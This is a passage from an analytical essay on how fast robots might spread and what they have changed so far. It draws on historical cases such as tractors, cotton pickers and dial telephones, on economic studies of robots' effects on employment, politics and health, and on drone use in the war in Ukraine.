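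Batteries should be less of a problem. A humanoid carries about 2 kilowatt-hours of battery and an electric car about 60, so a billion robots a year would need as much battery capacity as 33 million cars, which is less than twice the number of electric and plug-in hybrid cars that people bought in 2025. Robots on 20-hour days would also need spare packs. But even with two or three packs per robot, the suggestion Todd passes on in the forum discussion, that a billion robots a year would require ten times the world's lithium production, seems far too high.

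Robots might eventually make their own parts and build their own factories, which would change all of these calculations, but today's humanoids are far from able to do either.

### Ageing workforces and national plans

Employers in ageing countries have a reason to buy robots even when the payback is slow, because they can't find enough workers. Toyota may need about 400,000 robots from 2028, partly because of labour shortages, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026). That equals about eleven years of installations in all of Japan at the 2025 rate of 36,219 industrial robots a year. However, Toyota hasn't approved a budget, most of the robots would be conventional, and some would replace old equipment.

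An ageing population alone doesn't seem to speed up robot installation much. Japan, Germany and Italy have some of the oldest populations in the world, yet installations fell in all three in 2025, by 19%, 8% and 11%. South Korea's have stayed at around 31,000 a year since 2019. Companies buy robots when they build or refit factories, and an ageing country with a weak car industry may do little of either. Ageing might have more effect in care homes and hotels, which can't move abroad, but robots are least ready for that work.

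China has an ageing workforce and a government that wants robots. The IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports that the country has around 2 million factory robots, about 4.5 times as many as Japan. The national plan for 2026 to 2030 places robotics at the centre of industry, and thousands of regional and sectoral plans now have to follow it, according to the IFR's press release, *China Makes “AI-Powered Robots” Core of National Strategy*. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* reports that more than 140 Chinese companies make humanoids.

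Even under this plan, humanoids would enter commercial use only towards 2030. The IFR rules out mass adoption in factories or homes in the near and medium term, though many of its members sell machines that humanoids would compete with. China has about 730 million workers, so it would need nearly 150 million robots to cross the society threshold. Only the doubling path would produce that many, and China would have to keep most of them.

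The United States needs fewer robots, but in July 2026 it barred imports of new foreign-made humanoids, including those from the main supplier, China. Semafor's *US bans import of new Chinese robots* reports that the ban was imposed on security grounds and allows some case-by-case approvals. An Omdia analyst quoted by Liu (2026), in *China's humanoid robots have been taking over the global market*, expects it to do little harm to Chinese makers, many of which are looking to Europe instead. The ban may do more harm to American buyers. Fortune (2026) reports that Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025. If American companies together make 1,000 a year and double their output annually, they will need almost seven years to reach 100,000, the starting figure in the ten-year calculation.

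## How fast earlier machines spread and what they changed

A country with plenty of robots for sale could still change slowly, because employers have to decide to buy them and then reorganise work around them. Earlier machines give some idea of how long this takes. RethinkX mostly cites the car, which replaced the working horse. Tractors, cotton pickers, dial telephones and electric factory motors also replaced older ways of working, but a different obstacle delayed each one.

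### Horses and cars

Seba and colleagues estimate that horses provided 95% of private vehicle-miles on American roads in 1907 and less than 20% in 1922. Nobody recorded how far horses walked, so such figures rest on assumptions. RethinkX (2024) shows the calculation behind a similar claim about 1908 to 1923. The United States had about 200,000 cars and 20 million horses in 1908, and 13 million cars and 18 million horses in 1923. If a car covered six or seven times as far in a year as a horse, cars would have provided about 6% of the combined miles in 1908 and more than 80% in 1923.

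Most of those horses worked on farms and pulled ploughs more often than carriages, so the calculation probably understates how much road travel had switched. But the mileage ratio may be too high, which would overstate the switch. Nakicenovic, who studies how technologies replace one another, reports that in the 1930s horse-drawn vehicles covered 10 to 20 miles a day and motor vehicles 35 or more. If a car went only two and a half times as far as a horse, cars would have provided 64% of the miles in 1923.

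Counting cars and non-farm horses avoids both problems. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, give 3.45 million horses off farms in 1910 and 2.13 million in 1920. The Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997) lists about 458,000 cars in 1910 and 8.1 million in 1920. Cars therefore rose from 12% to 79% of the combined total in ten years. Nakicenovic makes a similar comparison and puts the halfway point of the switch to cars at 1917 and its end at 1930, about three decades after cars reached 1%.

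RethinkX is right that the change from horses to cars was fast. An economist at the International Monetary Fund, quoted in CleanTechnica's *The EV Transition Could Mirror The Horse To Model T Transition* (2017), also says it took only 10 to 15 years. It helped that prices fell and that cars needed few changes to their surroundings. Early models had large spoked wheels and wooden bodies, like buggies, and ran on roads built for horses. Only 8% of American roads had a hard surface in 1905, and the share didn't reach half until the 1940s.

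The car changed where people could live, shop and trade, since a business could now serve customers much further away. It replaced the horse but still needed a driver, so a man who delivered coal by wagon in 1907 might have been paid to deliver it by lorry in 1922. The car's spread is therefore good evidence of how fast people will replace one means of transport with another, but weaker evidence of how fast employers will replace people.

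Horses also stayed in use longer for other work. RethinkX's *What do you mean by this time we are the horses* says the American horse population peaked in the mid-1910s and had fallen to around three million by 1960. The decline took about 45 years, mostly because farmers kept their horses.

### Why farmers kept their horses

John Froelich built an early petrol tractor in Iowa in 1892, but only 3.6% of American farms had a tractor in 1920. According to Olmstead and Rhode, that share rose to 23% in 1940, 47% in 1950 and 81% in 1969. Large farms bought tractors first, so machines took over most of the pulling sooner than they reached most farms. Tractors supplied 11% of the pulling power on farms in 1920, 65% in 1940 and 97% in 1960.

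The main reason for the delay was that early tractors could do only some of a horse's work. They were huge machines that could plough a field but couldn't weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall of 1924 was the first general-purpose tractor that could. Rubber tyres, which arrived in 1932, made tractors much better at hauling. Until such improvements were common, a farmer who bought a tractor usually had to feed horses as well. Even in 1940, about four fifths of the farms with tractors still had horses or mules. A hotel could face the same problem with a robot that can clean the floors and make the beds but not scrub the bath.

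Farm size mattered too, because a large farm could spread the cost of a tractor over more land. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that 10% more cropland per farm raised the odds of having a tractor by about 8%. But some farmers bought or rented more land to make a tractor worthwhile, and in the years around the First World War at least 40% of tractors were used for some paid work on other people's farms. Robot leasing could help small firms in the same way.

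Ford cut the price of its Fordson tractor from $625 to $395 in 1922, but horses were getting cheaper too. Their real price more than halved between 1915 and 1925, partly because tractors reduced the demand for them. Feed also became cheaper as tractors helped farmers grow more. Horses therefore stayed competitive for years, although breeders already saw little future in them and were raising far fewer foals. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, add that horses needed more human labour than tractors did, so tractors became more attractive as farm wages rose.

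Human workers might similarly respond to competition by accepting lower pay. But a cleaner, unlike a plough horse, can look for another job, and many countries have minimum wages, so wages would probably fall less than horse prices did. Robots may therefore face less competition on price than tractors did.

By 1960 tractors saved at least 3.4 billion hours of work a year, equivalent to about 1.7 million full-time workers. Olmstead and Rhode attribute more than a quarter of the fall in farm employment since 1910 to tractors, and calculate that there would have been almost a million more farms without them. Farmers had once used 22% of their harvested cropland to feed their working animals. Tractors freed most of that land to grow food for people, which pushed down crop prices and probably added to the farm crisis between the wars.

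Tractors spread slowly in the cotton states. In 1940, 45% of farms in the northern plains had one, but fewer than 4% did in Alabama, Kentucky, Mississippi and Tennessee. One reason was that a planter who used a tractor in spring might send away the workers needed for the autumn harvest. Until a machine could pick cotton, planters had little reason to mechanise the rest of the year's work.

### A century of failed cotton pickers

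Inventors had been trying to build that machine since at least 1850, when one of them obtained a patent. Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting* counts more than 1,800 patents over the following hundred years. Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton* explains that the task was difficult because the bolls on a cotton plant don't all ripen at once. A machine had to pick the ripe ones and leave the plant fit for another picking. Hand pickers could do this easily, so cotton is an old example of the trouble machines have with soft, irregular objects.

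In the 1940s, International Harvester had a cotton-picking machine good enough to sell. Growers also needed chemicals to strip the leaves and control weeds, plants that ripened more evenly, and gins that could clean the dirtier cotton that machines picked. Once all of this was available, machine harvesting spread quickly, from about 6% of American cotton in 1949 to 78% in 1964, with most of the increase after 1954.

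Historians disagree about whether machines drove workers out of the cotton fields. Holley (2000), in *The Second Great Emancipation*, argues that labourers in the Mississippi Delta had already left for better opportunities, and that the mechanical picker allowed cotton growing to continue without them. The rural black population of the South fell by 21% in the 1940s, before machines picked much cotton, which gives this view some support. But statistical evidence from twelve cotton states between 1949 and 1964 suggests that a fall in growers' demand for labour, caused partly by machines, did more to end hand picking than the pull of other jobs. Each account could be true of a different decade.

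Heinicke and Grove's *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over* describes a South whose rural labour force had largely left by 1970 and whose social system was barely recognisable after twenty years. Cotton harvesting was narrow work, and the machines involved had no intelligence. This is probably the best precedent for narrow machines helping to transform a region quickly. But someone who looked at the patents in 1900 could easily have expected the change fifty years too soon, which is a reason to be cautious about forecasts.

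### The telephone operator's other jobs

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented an automatic telephone switch in 1889. Callers would eventually turn a dial, which sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange to connect the call. According to the Richmond Fed, Strowger offered the system to the Bell companies, which didn't reply. Their managers believed human operators were more flexible and gave better service.

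*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces what happened next at AT&T, the parent of the Bell companies. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. Dial service covered 32% of the Bell System by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but it didn't replace the last operators, on an island off California, until 1978. AT&T was the country's largest employer, made its own equipment and could afford to invest, so the usual obstacles don't explain why this took 89 years.

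Part of the explanation is that operators did more than connect calls. They timed calls, wrote billing tickets, looked up numbers and helped in emergencies. To replace them, AT&T had to find another way to do each job. It also had to issue new telephones and directories, rewire exchanges and teach the public to dial. Telephone numbers had to change too, because callers in large cities gave the operator an exchange name and four digits, and a dial had only digits. AT&T solved this by putting letters on the dial, so callers could enter the first letters of the name.

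Market size explains much of the remaining delay. An exchange area with 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections between pairs of subscribers. In large cities, operators' work therefore grew faster than the number of customers, and machines saved a lot of money. A small town could manage with a few operators, so AT&T had less reason to replace them until switches improved or the town grew.

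Within a given city, the change could be sudden. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, find that the number of young women who worked as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80% immediately after a city switched to dialling. This had been one of the most common jobs for young American women, but their overall employment didn't fall, because offices and restaurants hired more of them. However, ten years after the switch, women who had already been operators when it happened were less likely to have a job than similar women elsewhere, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

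The economists contrast this with machines that do a self-contained job. Households could replace hand laundry with a washing machine without changing much else. A robot waiter is closer to the telephone switch, because serving food is tied to taking orders, clearing tables and bringing the bill at the right time. A task that is easy for a robot can therefore be hard for an employer to automate.

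### New motors in old factories

Electric power reached American cities in the early 1880s, and inventors already had usable motors. Yet in 1899, electric motors provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. They provided about half by 1920 and nearly 80% by the end of the 1920s.

Paul David, an economic historian, made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long metal shafts near the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Engineers placed machines close to the shafts, often on several floors, because longer shafts wasted more power. At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

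The large gains came when engineers put a separate motor on each machine. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, add cranes overhead, and stop one machine without stopping the others. Such factories worked best in lighter, single-story buildings. But owners had little reason to knock down steam plants that still had years of use left, and few architects or managers knew how to design the new factories. Electricity from power companies also had to become cheaper and more reliable. These changes came together in the 1920s, and David attributed roughly half of that decade's speed-up in manufacturing productivity growth to electrification.

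Electric motors mostly replaced steam engines rather than workers, but they still changed factory jobs. Conveyors and cranes took over much of the carrying, and moving production lines became easier to build. A humanoid robot put in a worker's place may be useful but limited by a workplace designed for people, much as a large electric motor was limited by the shafts built for steam engines.

### Why national growth barely moved

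Economists estimate how much a technology adds to growth mainly from how much of the economy uses it and how much it improves output there. Both are small at first. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts used this method to estimate that steam added almost nothing to the growth of output per worker in Britain before 1830, although James Watt had patented his improved engine in 1769. He estimated that steam's contribution, including railways and steamships, peaked at about 0.4 percentage points a year between 1850 and 1870.

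Electricity had a larger effect. Crafts put its contribution to American growth at about half a percentage point a year in the first two decades of the twentieth century, and about one point in the 1920s. Gerben Bakker, Crafts and Pieter Woltjer later found that productivity growth between 1899 and 1941 came from many industries and many kinds of innovation, rather than mostly from one dominant technology such as electricity.

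To meet the growth threshold, world output would have to grow by about 9% a year, six percentage points faster than now. If robots added as much to world growth as electricity added to US growth in its best decade, they would provide about one of those six points.

A machine can transform a trade without noticeably changing national growth, because most trades are a small part of the economy. Nearly 190,000 people worked as telephone operators in the United States in 1930, about 0.4% of the workforce. If switches had replaced all of them overnight and they had all found equally productive work, national output would have risen once, by about 0.4%. The change actually took decades, so the gain in any one year was too small to notice. Machines can transform a region in the same way. Mechanical cotton pickers could replace field workers across Mississippi while most Americans noticed only slightly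 cheaper shirts.

American growth stayed near 2% a year through the arrival of electricity, modern chemistry and computers, as the economist Matt Clancy points out in *The Great Inflection*, his debate with Besiroglu about AI and growth. New technologies may have kept growth at that rate as improvements to older ones ran out. Steady growth therefore doesn't show that the machines were unimportant, and it is a poor argument against a coming change in work.

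### When the clock starts

How long each change took depends on when one starts counting. None of the machines replaced half of what came before it within 25 years of its first version.

| Machine | First version | Period of fast spread | Share at start and end | Years from first version to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, compared with non-farm horses | 1880s | 1910–1920 | 12% to 79% | About 30 |
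| Tractors, share of farm pulling power | 1892 | 1920–1940 | 11% to 65% | About 40 |
| Cotton pickers, share of the harvest | 1850 (patent) | 1949–1964 | 6% to 78% | About 110 |
| Dial service, share of the Bell System | 1889 | 1919–1940 | 0% to 60% | Nearly 50 |
| Electric motors, share of factory power | 1880s | 1899–1929 | Under 5% to nearly 80% | About 35 |

Only cars took over most of their work within ten years of starting to spread quickly, which is the pace the sector threshold requires. Mechanical cotton pickers came close, but they didn't reach half of the harvest until about 1960. Tractors, dial telephones and electric motors each increased their share of the work by only about 30 percentage points in their fastest decade.

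RethinkX measures the car's replacement of the horse from 1907, when the United States already had 140,000 cars, or about 4% of the combined number of cars and non-farm horses. Doing 4% of American work would take nearly 7 million robots, if each did one person's job. If makers started at 100,000 robots a year and then grew as fast as Tesla's electric car business did, they would need more than eight years to build that many, even if every robot went to the United States. On that path, robots in 2035 would be at about the same stage as cars were in 1907.

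RethinkX's *When will the disruption of labor occur* (2026) forecasts that the disruption of labour will be largely complete by 2045. If the disruption followed a symmetrical S-shaped curve from now until then, it would be about half complete by 2036, well past the society threshold. The forecast therefore depends on whether the curve has already started to climb, which the history of the car can't show.

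RethinkX's choice of examples also favours speed. Seba and colleagues say that a disruption has followed every time a technology cut costs by a factor of ten or more. Even if that is true, it concerns whether a technology wins, not how long it takes. Nakicenovic found that new energy sources and new ways of propelling merchant ships took more than 80 years to replace half of the older ones. A robot at $10 an hour, the cost in RethinkX's example, has only a threefold cost advantage over a worker who earns $30.

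An earlier RethinkX forecast already looks far too optimistic. In *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030*, Arbib and Seba (2017) predicted that fleets of driverless electric cars would provide 95% of American passenger miles by 2030, within ten years of regulatory approval. In late 2026, driverless taxis provide perhaps 1% of American ride-hailing trips, and ride-hailing is a small part of all travel.

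A single sector in one country is also weak evidence about a whole society. Over about half a century, tractors had by 1960 replaced workers equal to less than 3% of that year's American workforce. Robots would have to make changes of that size in many industries at once to do a fifth of a country's paid work. A robot that could do many jobs might manage this, because makers could sell the same machine to hotels, warehouses and kitchens. But the electric motor was also useful in almost every industry, and each industry still took time to learn how to use it.

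### Whether organisations set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a general argument from this kind of history, with the electrification of factories as a main example. They distinguish advances in AI methods from the products companies build with them, and both from the changes people and organisations make to use those products. A model can improve in months, but a hospital may need years to rewrite its procedures, retrain its staff and agree on who is responsible for mistakes. In dangerous work, organisations also have to introduce a system gradually, because they can learn how it fails only by using it.

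In November 2026 they restated their position with Rishi Bommasani, another AI researcher. By then AI had advanced far beyond the systems of early 2025, and the three accept that it is transformative and will probably keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still expect the pace of social change to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on AI's capabilities.

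The roboticist Brooks holds a similar view of robots. He writes that getting something to work at scale is "orders of magnitude harder" than satisfying the first few dozen customers, and that people wrongly assume supply chains and customer support will take care of themselves. The slow spread of driverless taxis after Waymo's first public rides fits this view, though the software caused part of the delay.

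If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a transformation within ten years is unlikely with or without AGI. Their argument is therefore more a reason to doubt the deadline than to think that robots need general intelligence. It is also stronger for hospitals, where procedures depend on one another, than for households, which have almost nothing to reorganise when they buy a laundry robot.

People now adopt new technologies faster than they used to, but robots may not spread as fast as chatbots have. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after their invention, with shorter delays for newer ones. Smartphones and chatbots have since reached huge numbers of people within a few years. However, a chatbot runs on a computer or phone that its user already owns, while each robot has to be manufactured.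 Chatbot user counts also include people who tried one only once, whereas a robot changes a country's work only through the hours it works.

Some new technologies can spread quickly because they fit into existing ways of working. Feigenbaum and Gross mention hybrid seed corn, which spread quickly where it suited local conditions because farmers could plant it without changing much else. The first cars likewise did well on roads made for horses. Humanoid makers hope for a similar advantage, since a robot with legs and hands could in principle use the same stairs, trolleys and cupboards as people. A hotel would then not need to rebuild anything, whereas factory owners had to rebuild to use electric motors.

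Tamay Besiroglu, Clancy's opponent in the debate about growth, takes this further. He argues that past automation was slow to bring benefits because each machine did a small part of the work and required many expensive changes around it. An AI that could do everything a person can would take over many tasks at once with far fewer changes, and it would help design those that remained. This is a plausible response to the example of the telephone switch, because a machine that could talk to callers, keep the bills and connect the calls would have replaced an operator much more easily than a switch did.

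But the advantage Besiroglu describes comes from generality, so narrow robots would get only part of it. In a care home, the person who brings a resident's lunch may also notice that yesterday's was left uneaten and tell a nurse. If a robot that can only carry trays brings lunch instead, someone else has to check who is eating.

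## What robots have changed so far in work, politics and war

Economists can measure what robots have done to jobs because one kind, the industrial arm, has been spreading for over thirty years. The number of these arms in the United States and western Europe quadrupled between 1993 and 2007, but from such a low base that the United States gained only about one robot per thousand workers. The effect of such a small increase is hard to separate from other changes that affected factory workers in those years, especially the surge in imports from China.

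### Separating robots from other shocks

Simple comparisons can make robots look better for jobs than they are, because a company that buys robots may already have been growing. They can also make robots look worse, because a town with many robots may have lost its factories to foreign competition.

To avoid this, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, predicted how many robots each part of the United States would get. They divided the mainland into 722 commuting zones, areas in which most people both live and work, and calculated each zone's exposure from the mix of industries it had before most robots arrived:

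exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

If a fifth of a town's workers make cars, and the car industry adds 10 robots per thousand workers while the town's other industries add none, the town's exposure is 2 robots per thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo then checked whether jobs and wages did worse in the more exposed zones.

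American carmakers might have bought robots because of problems that would have hurt their workers anyway, such as bad relations with unions. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted American adoption from the number of robots that the same industries added in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden. American labor disputes don't lead Danish factories to buy robots, so a pattern common to Europe and the United States probably reflects better robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo also controlled for Chinese imports and routine jobs, and confirmed that the zones more exposed to robots had not been on a different path between 1970 and 1990.

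Robots and Chinese imports mostly affected different factories, which makes their effects easier to tell apart. Manufacturing industries that added more robots tended to face a smaller rise in Chinese imports. The method's main weakness is that it covers only 19 industries, and carmakers owned 38% of the robots. If something else hurt car workers across the rich world at the same time, its effects could be mistaken for those of robots. The results hold when Acemoglu and Restrepo leave out Detroit or treat the car industry separately.

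### American losses and German offsets

In an American commuting zone, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with a job by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone that gained none. That is about six jobs lost per robot, although Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that a robot does the work of only three people. Most of the losses beyond those three were in shops, construction and personal services, whose customers had less to spend.

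The national loss was smaller, because people elsewhere gained from cheaper goods and higher profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate it at 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 jobs in all, which is only about 0.3% of American jobs. This figure is less certain than the local one, because comparing zones doesn't measure effects that are the same in all of them. They had to estimate those effects with a model, which assumes, for example, that robots cut the cost of the tasks they take over by 30%.

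Germany had far more robots per worker, but robots hardly changed total employment there. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied much the same method to 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014, controlling for trade with China and eastern Europe and for investment in computers. It found that each robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs, while services gained about two. Most of the new jobs were in services that firms buy from other firms, such as IT, security and cleaning.

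These German estimates are imprecise. Regions with similar industries tend to go through similar economic ups and downs, and once Dauth and colleagues account for this, neither the loss of manufacturing jobs nor the gain in service jobs is clearly different from zero. The finding that robots caused no large fall in total employment is more certain than the estimate for either sector.

German factory workers mostly kept their jobs. Those in regions more exposed to robots were more likely to stay at the same plant, often in a new and better-paid role, while the plant hired fewer young people. Young people started their careers in services instead, and more of them went to university. But workers who had to leave their plant lost a lot of income, so incomes diverged among people who had been doing similar work, even though the average was stable.

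Labor institutions and car exports could help explain why Germany did better than the United States. Dauth and colleagues found that manufacturing lost more jobs where unions were weaker. The service jobs came mainly from robots in the car industry, and Germany exports a lot of cars, so cheaper production could win customers abroad. A country whose robots make goods only for its own market might gain less.

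### Why firms with robots hire more people

Studies of individual firms usually find that those with robots grow. The World Economic Forum's *How Does Using Robots in Manufacturing Impact Employment?* (2020) describes research on 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. Firms that adopted robots increased their workers' hours by 10.9%. Yet a 20-percentage-point rise in robot use within an industry was associated with a 3.2% fall in that industry's employment.

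Both findings can be true because firms compete. For example, one of two factories with 1,000 workers each might buy robots, cut its prices and take customers from the other. If it grows to 1,100 workers while its rival shrinks to 850, anyone who compares the two would conclude that robots create jobs, although the industry has lost 50.

Gains in other industries, as in Germany, or in other countries may offset some of those losses. A regional study measures the effects on shops near the factory but misses most of the gains to distant customers. Evidence about firms therefore can't establish what robots do to a whole industry, and regional evidence only partly shows their effect on a country.

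*Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) matched Dutch import records with tax data from 2009 to 2020 to follow both firms and their workers. Compared with similar firms, those that adopted robots produced about 15% more and employed 4% more people, but the share of their income that went to workers fell by about five percentage points. Pay was 5.4% lower for people whose tasks robots could do, mainly blue-collar workers in routine jobs, and 3.4% higher for everyone else.

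Those pay gaps shrink to a loss of 1% and a gain of 1.5% when the comparison follows the same person over time. Much of the apparent benefit to other workers arises because firms that later bought robots already employed people with higher earning power. The study may also count some firms that hardly use robots as adopters, since a firm qualifies once it has imported about €2,500 worth. Few industrial arms cost so little, though Acemoglu and colleagues got similar results with other cut-offs.

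### China's faster change

China added most of its factory robots after 2010, so its workers had less time to adjust. Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024), in *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, used a national survey of the same people, repeated every two years from 2010 to 2016. When a city's exposure to robots rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, its residents' chance of having a job fell by about five percentage points, or 7%. Hourly pay fell by 8%, but people who kept their jobs worked 8% more hours, so their annual earnings barely changed.

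Less educated workers bore most of these losses. Older workers retired earlier, and younger ones were more likely to take technical training. The effects are large for a country that still had fewer robots per worker than the United States or Europe. Each robot in China may have replaced more people, but cities with many electronics and car factories were also changing in other ways that could have affected workers. Giuntella and colleagues use European robot adoption to reduce this problem, but this method can't rule out a shock that hit the same industries everywhere.

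Robots may sometimes save jobs that a factory would otherwise lose. In *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*, Ma, Yu and Zhang (2025) studied Chinese areas where exports had slowed. Where the slowdown was average, employment did about 0.16 percentage points better in an area with many new robots than in one with few. This small benefit does not necessarily contradict the job losses that Giuntella and colleagues found, because robots can replace some workers while keeping the factory open for the rest.

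Some Chinese claims are much more dramatic. Giuntella and colleagues repeat reports that the electronics maker Foxconn replaced more than 400,000 jobs with robots between 2012 and 2016, and that Zhejiang province replaced two million workers in two years. The Zhejiang figure is hard to believe, because China had only about a quarter of a million industrial robots at the end of 2015. Even if all of them had been in Zhejiang, each would have had to replace eight people. Officials probably counted other machinery, and perhaps jobs that disappeared for other reasons.

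### How much robots added to productivity

Graetz and Michaels (2018) produced the best-known estimate for whole economies in *Robots at work*, which compared industries in 17 countries between 1993 and 2007. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. In a summary of an earlier version, they put this at about a sixth of all productivity growth in those countries. Total employment did not fall significantly, though low-skilled workers' share of it did.

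Graetz and Michaels also had to allow for the possibility that successful industries buy more robots, so they predicted adoption from the work people did in each industry before robots were common. They used two separate measures, the share of hours in occupations that robots could later replace and how much of the work involved reaching and handling. An industry with a lot of such work had more reason to buy robots, whether or not it was doing well.

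Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) reanalysed the data and found that most industries bought hardly any robots, so the original results depend largely on comparing a few heavy users, such as carmakers, with industries that differ from them in many other ways. According to their earlier working paper, the gap in robot adoption between the middle and top of the range was almost 90 times the gap between the bottom and middle. When they looked only at industries that used robots, the effect on wages became negative. One of the two predictors also did not rise steadily with robot use, which makes results based on it less reliable.

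Later estimates, which cover more countries and run to 2017, suggest that the productivity effect may have shrunk in recent years to less than half its earlier size. Momoda, Ogawa and Shimizu (2024), in *Automation and Growth Patterns in an Open Economy*, examined 62 countries from 1994 to 2019 and found that faster growth in the number of robots was associated with faster economic growth only where factories already had many robots. Even there, economic growth might have caused the increase in robots, since companies buy more equipment when the economy is growing.

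If the estimate of 0.36 percentage points a year is right, robots added about as much to growth as steam did at its peak in Britain. But that is only about a seventeenth of the extra growth needed to meet the growth threshold.

### Votes

In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) used surveys from 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 to test whether losing a job to a machine changes how people vote.

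A person's current job is a poor guide to how robots have affected them. A welder who lost a job to a robot and now drives a taxi would look unaffected by that measure. So the three political economists used each person's characteristics, such as education, to estimate which jobs that person would probably have held before robots spread. They combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adding robots. People more exposed to robots by this measure were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after accounting for their views on immigration and other common explanations.

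The result is plausible, but its measure of exposure can't fully separate the effect of robots from other influences on the same people. A less educated man in an industrial region scores high on exposure, but he may also have moved right because of austerity or a change in what the parties offered. Comparing countries and years that added robots at different speeds helps, but other things also changed at different speeds.

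In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016, and therefore the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years before the election. Clinton lost each of those states by less than one percentage point, so even a small effect from robots could have decided the election. Many other small effects could also have decided it, and the calculation holds all of them constant.

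### Families and health

Anelli, Giuntella and Stella, in *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, found that Americans in areas more exposed to robots were less likely to marry and more likely to divorce or live with a partner unmarried. The total number of births did not change noticeably, but more were outside marriage. They think this happened because robots hurt men's earnings more than women's, which made marriage less attractive. In China, according to The Register's *Industrial Robots in China Push People Out of Jobs, Slash Wages*, families exposed to robots took on more debt and had slightly fewer children, but spent more time and money on the children they had.

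The most serious social effect researchers have reported is an increase in deaths. In *Death by Robots?* (2022), O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani estimated that one more robot per thousand American workers led to about eight extra deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and nearly four per 100,000 women of that age. Roughly 500 in every 100,000 men that age died each year at the time, so the increase for men was about 1.5%. They also linked robots to more suicides among middle-aged men and to about 12% of the rise in overdose deaths among working-age adults.

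Those overdose deaths are especially hard to attribute to robots. Opioids spread through many of the same industrial areas in the same years, and workers injured on the job were among those prescribed them. An area with heavy manufacturing could therefore have had more robots and more overdoses without one causing the other. Earlier research on factory closures shows that losing a job can harm health, so some effect is likely, but its size is uncertain.

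Robots also prevent injuries by taking over dangerous tasks. Gihleb, Giuntella, Stella and Wang found in *Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health* (2022) that a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure to robots reduced American workplace injuries by about 1.2 a year per 100 workers, but deaths from drugs and alcohol rose. In Germany, the same increase cut disability by 5% with no clear harm to mental health, which fits the evidence that German workers mostly kept their jobs. Luo, Tang and colleagues report in *Robots as Guardians* (2026) that accidents and deaths fell sharply in Chinese workplaces that adopted robots.

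All these studies of social effects rely on some version of the exposure measure, so they share its weaknesses and are not independent confirmations that robots cause political and social harm. The larger American effects also fit a simpler explanation, that people suffer when they lose good jobs and have little support, whatever caused the loss.

### Drones in Ukraine

Robots changed the war in Ukraine much faster than they have changed any industry. The most common armed type is the first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers into a target while watching video from its camera. It costs a few hundred dollars and uses many parts developed for hobbyists. In December 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky promised that Ukraine would make a million drones in 2024. Officials later put that year's output at more than two million.

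By early 2025, small drones accounted for 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed, according to Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence research institute. Artillery had dominated the first year of the full-scale war, so the shift to drones took about three years. Watling and Reynolds draw heavily on interviews with Ukrainian forces, who might overstate the success of their own weapons. But UN human rights monitors also recorded the shift, finding that short-range drones caused 27% of civilian deaths and 30% of civilian injuries in Ukraine in January 2025, more than any other weapon.

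Drones changed strategy as well as casualty figures in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Neither army could easily gather tanks and troops for an attack without being seen, so both spread out their forces, and advances became slow and brought heavy losses. Ukraine, which had almost no warships left, used drone boats and missiles to drive much of Russia's fleet out of the western Black Sea. The war also encouraged the Pentagon to look for cheap robotic weapons it could buy in large numbers, according to Stanford University's technology review. Drones didn't replace soldiers or artillery, and Watling and Reynolds argue that they work best alongside both.

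People flew nearly all the small drones. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, or roughly 0.5% of that year's production. In a typical design, a person chose the target and software guided only the last part of the flight. Long-range attack drones usually flew without a pilot, but many followed a programmed route to fixed coordinates, which takes no more intelligence than a factory arm needs to repeat stored positions.

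The share of drones with some autonomy has probably risen since, because jamming can cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Bondar estimated that autonomous guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. But more jamming doesn't necessarily lead to more autonomy, because armies can also connect a drone to its pilot with a long fibre-optic cable, which jamming doesn't affect and which leaves a person in control.

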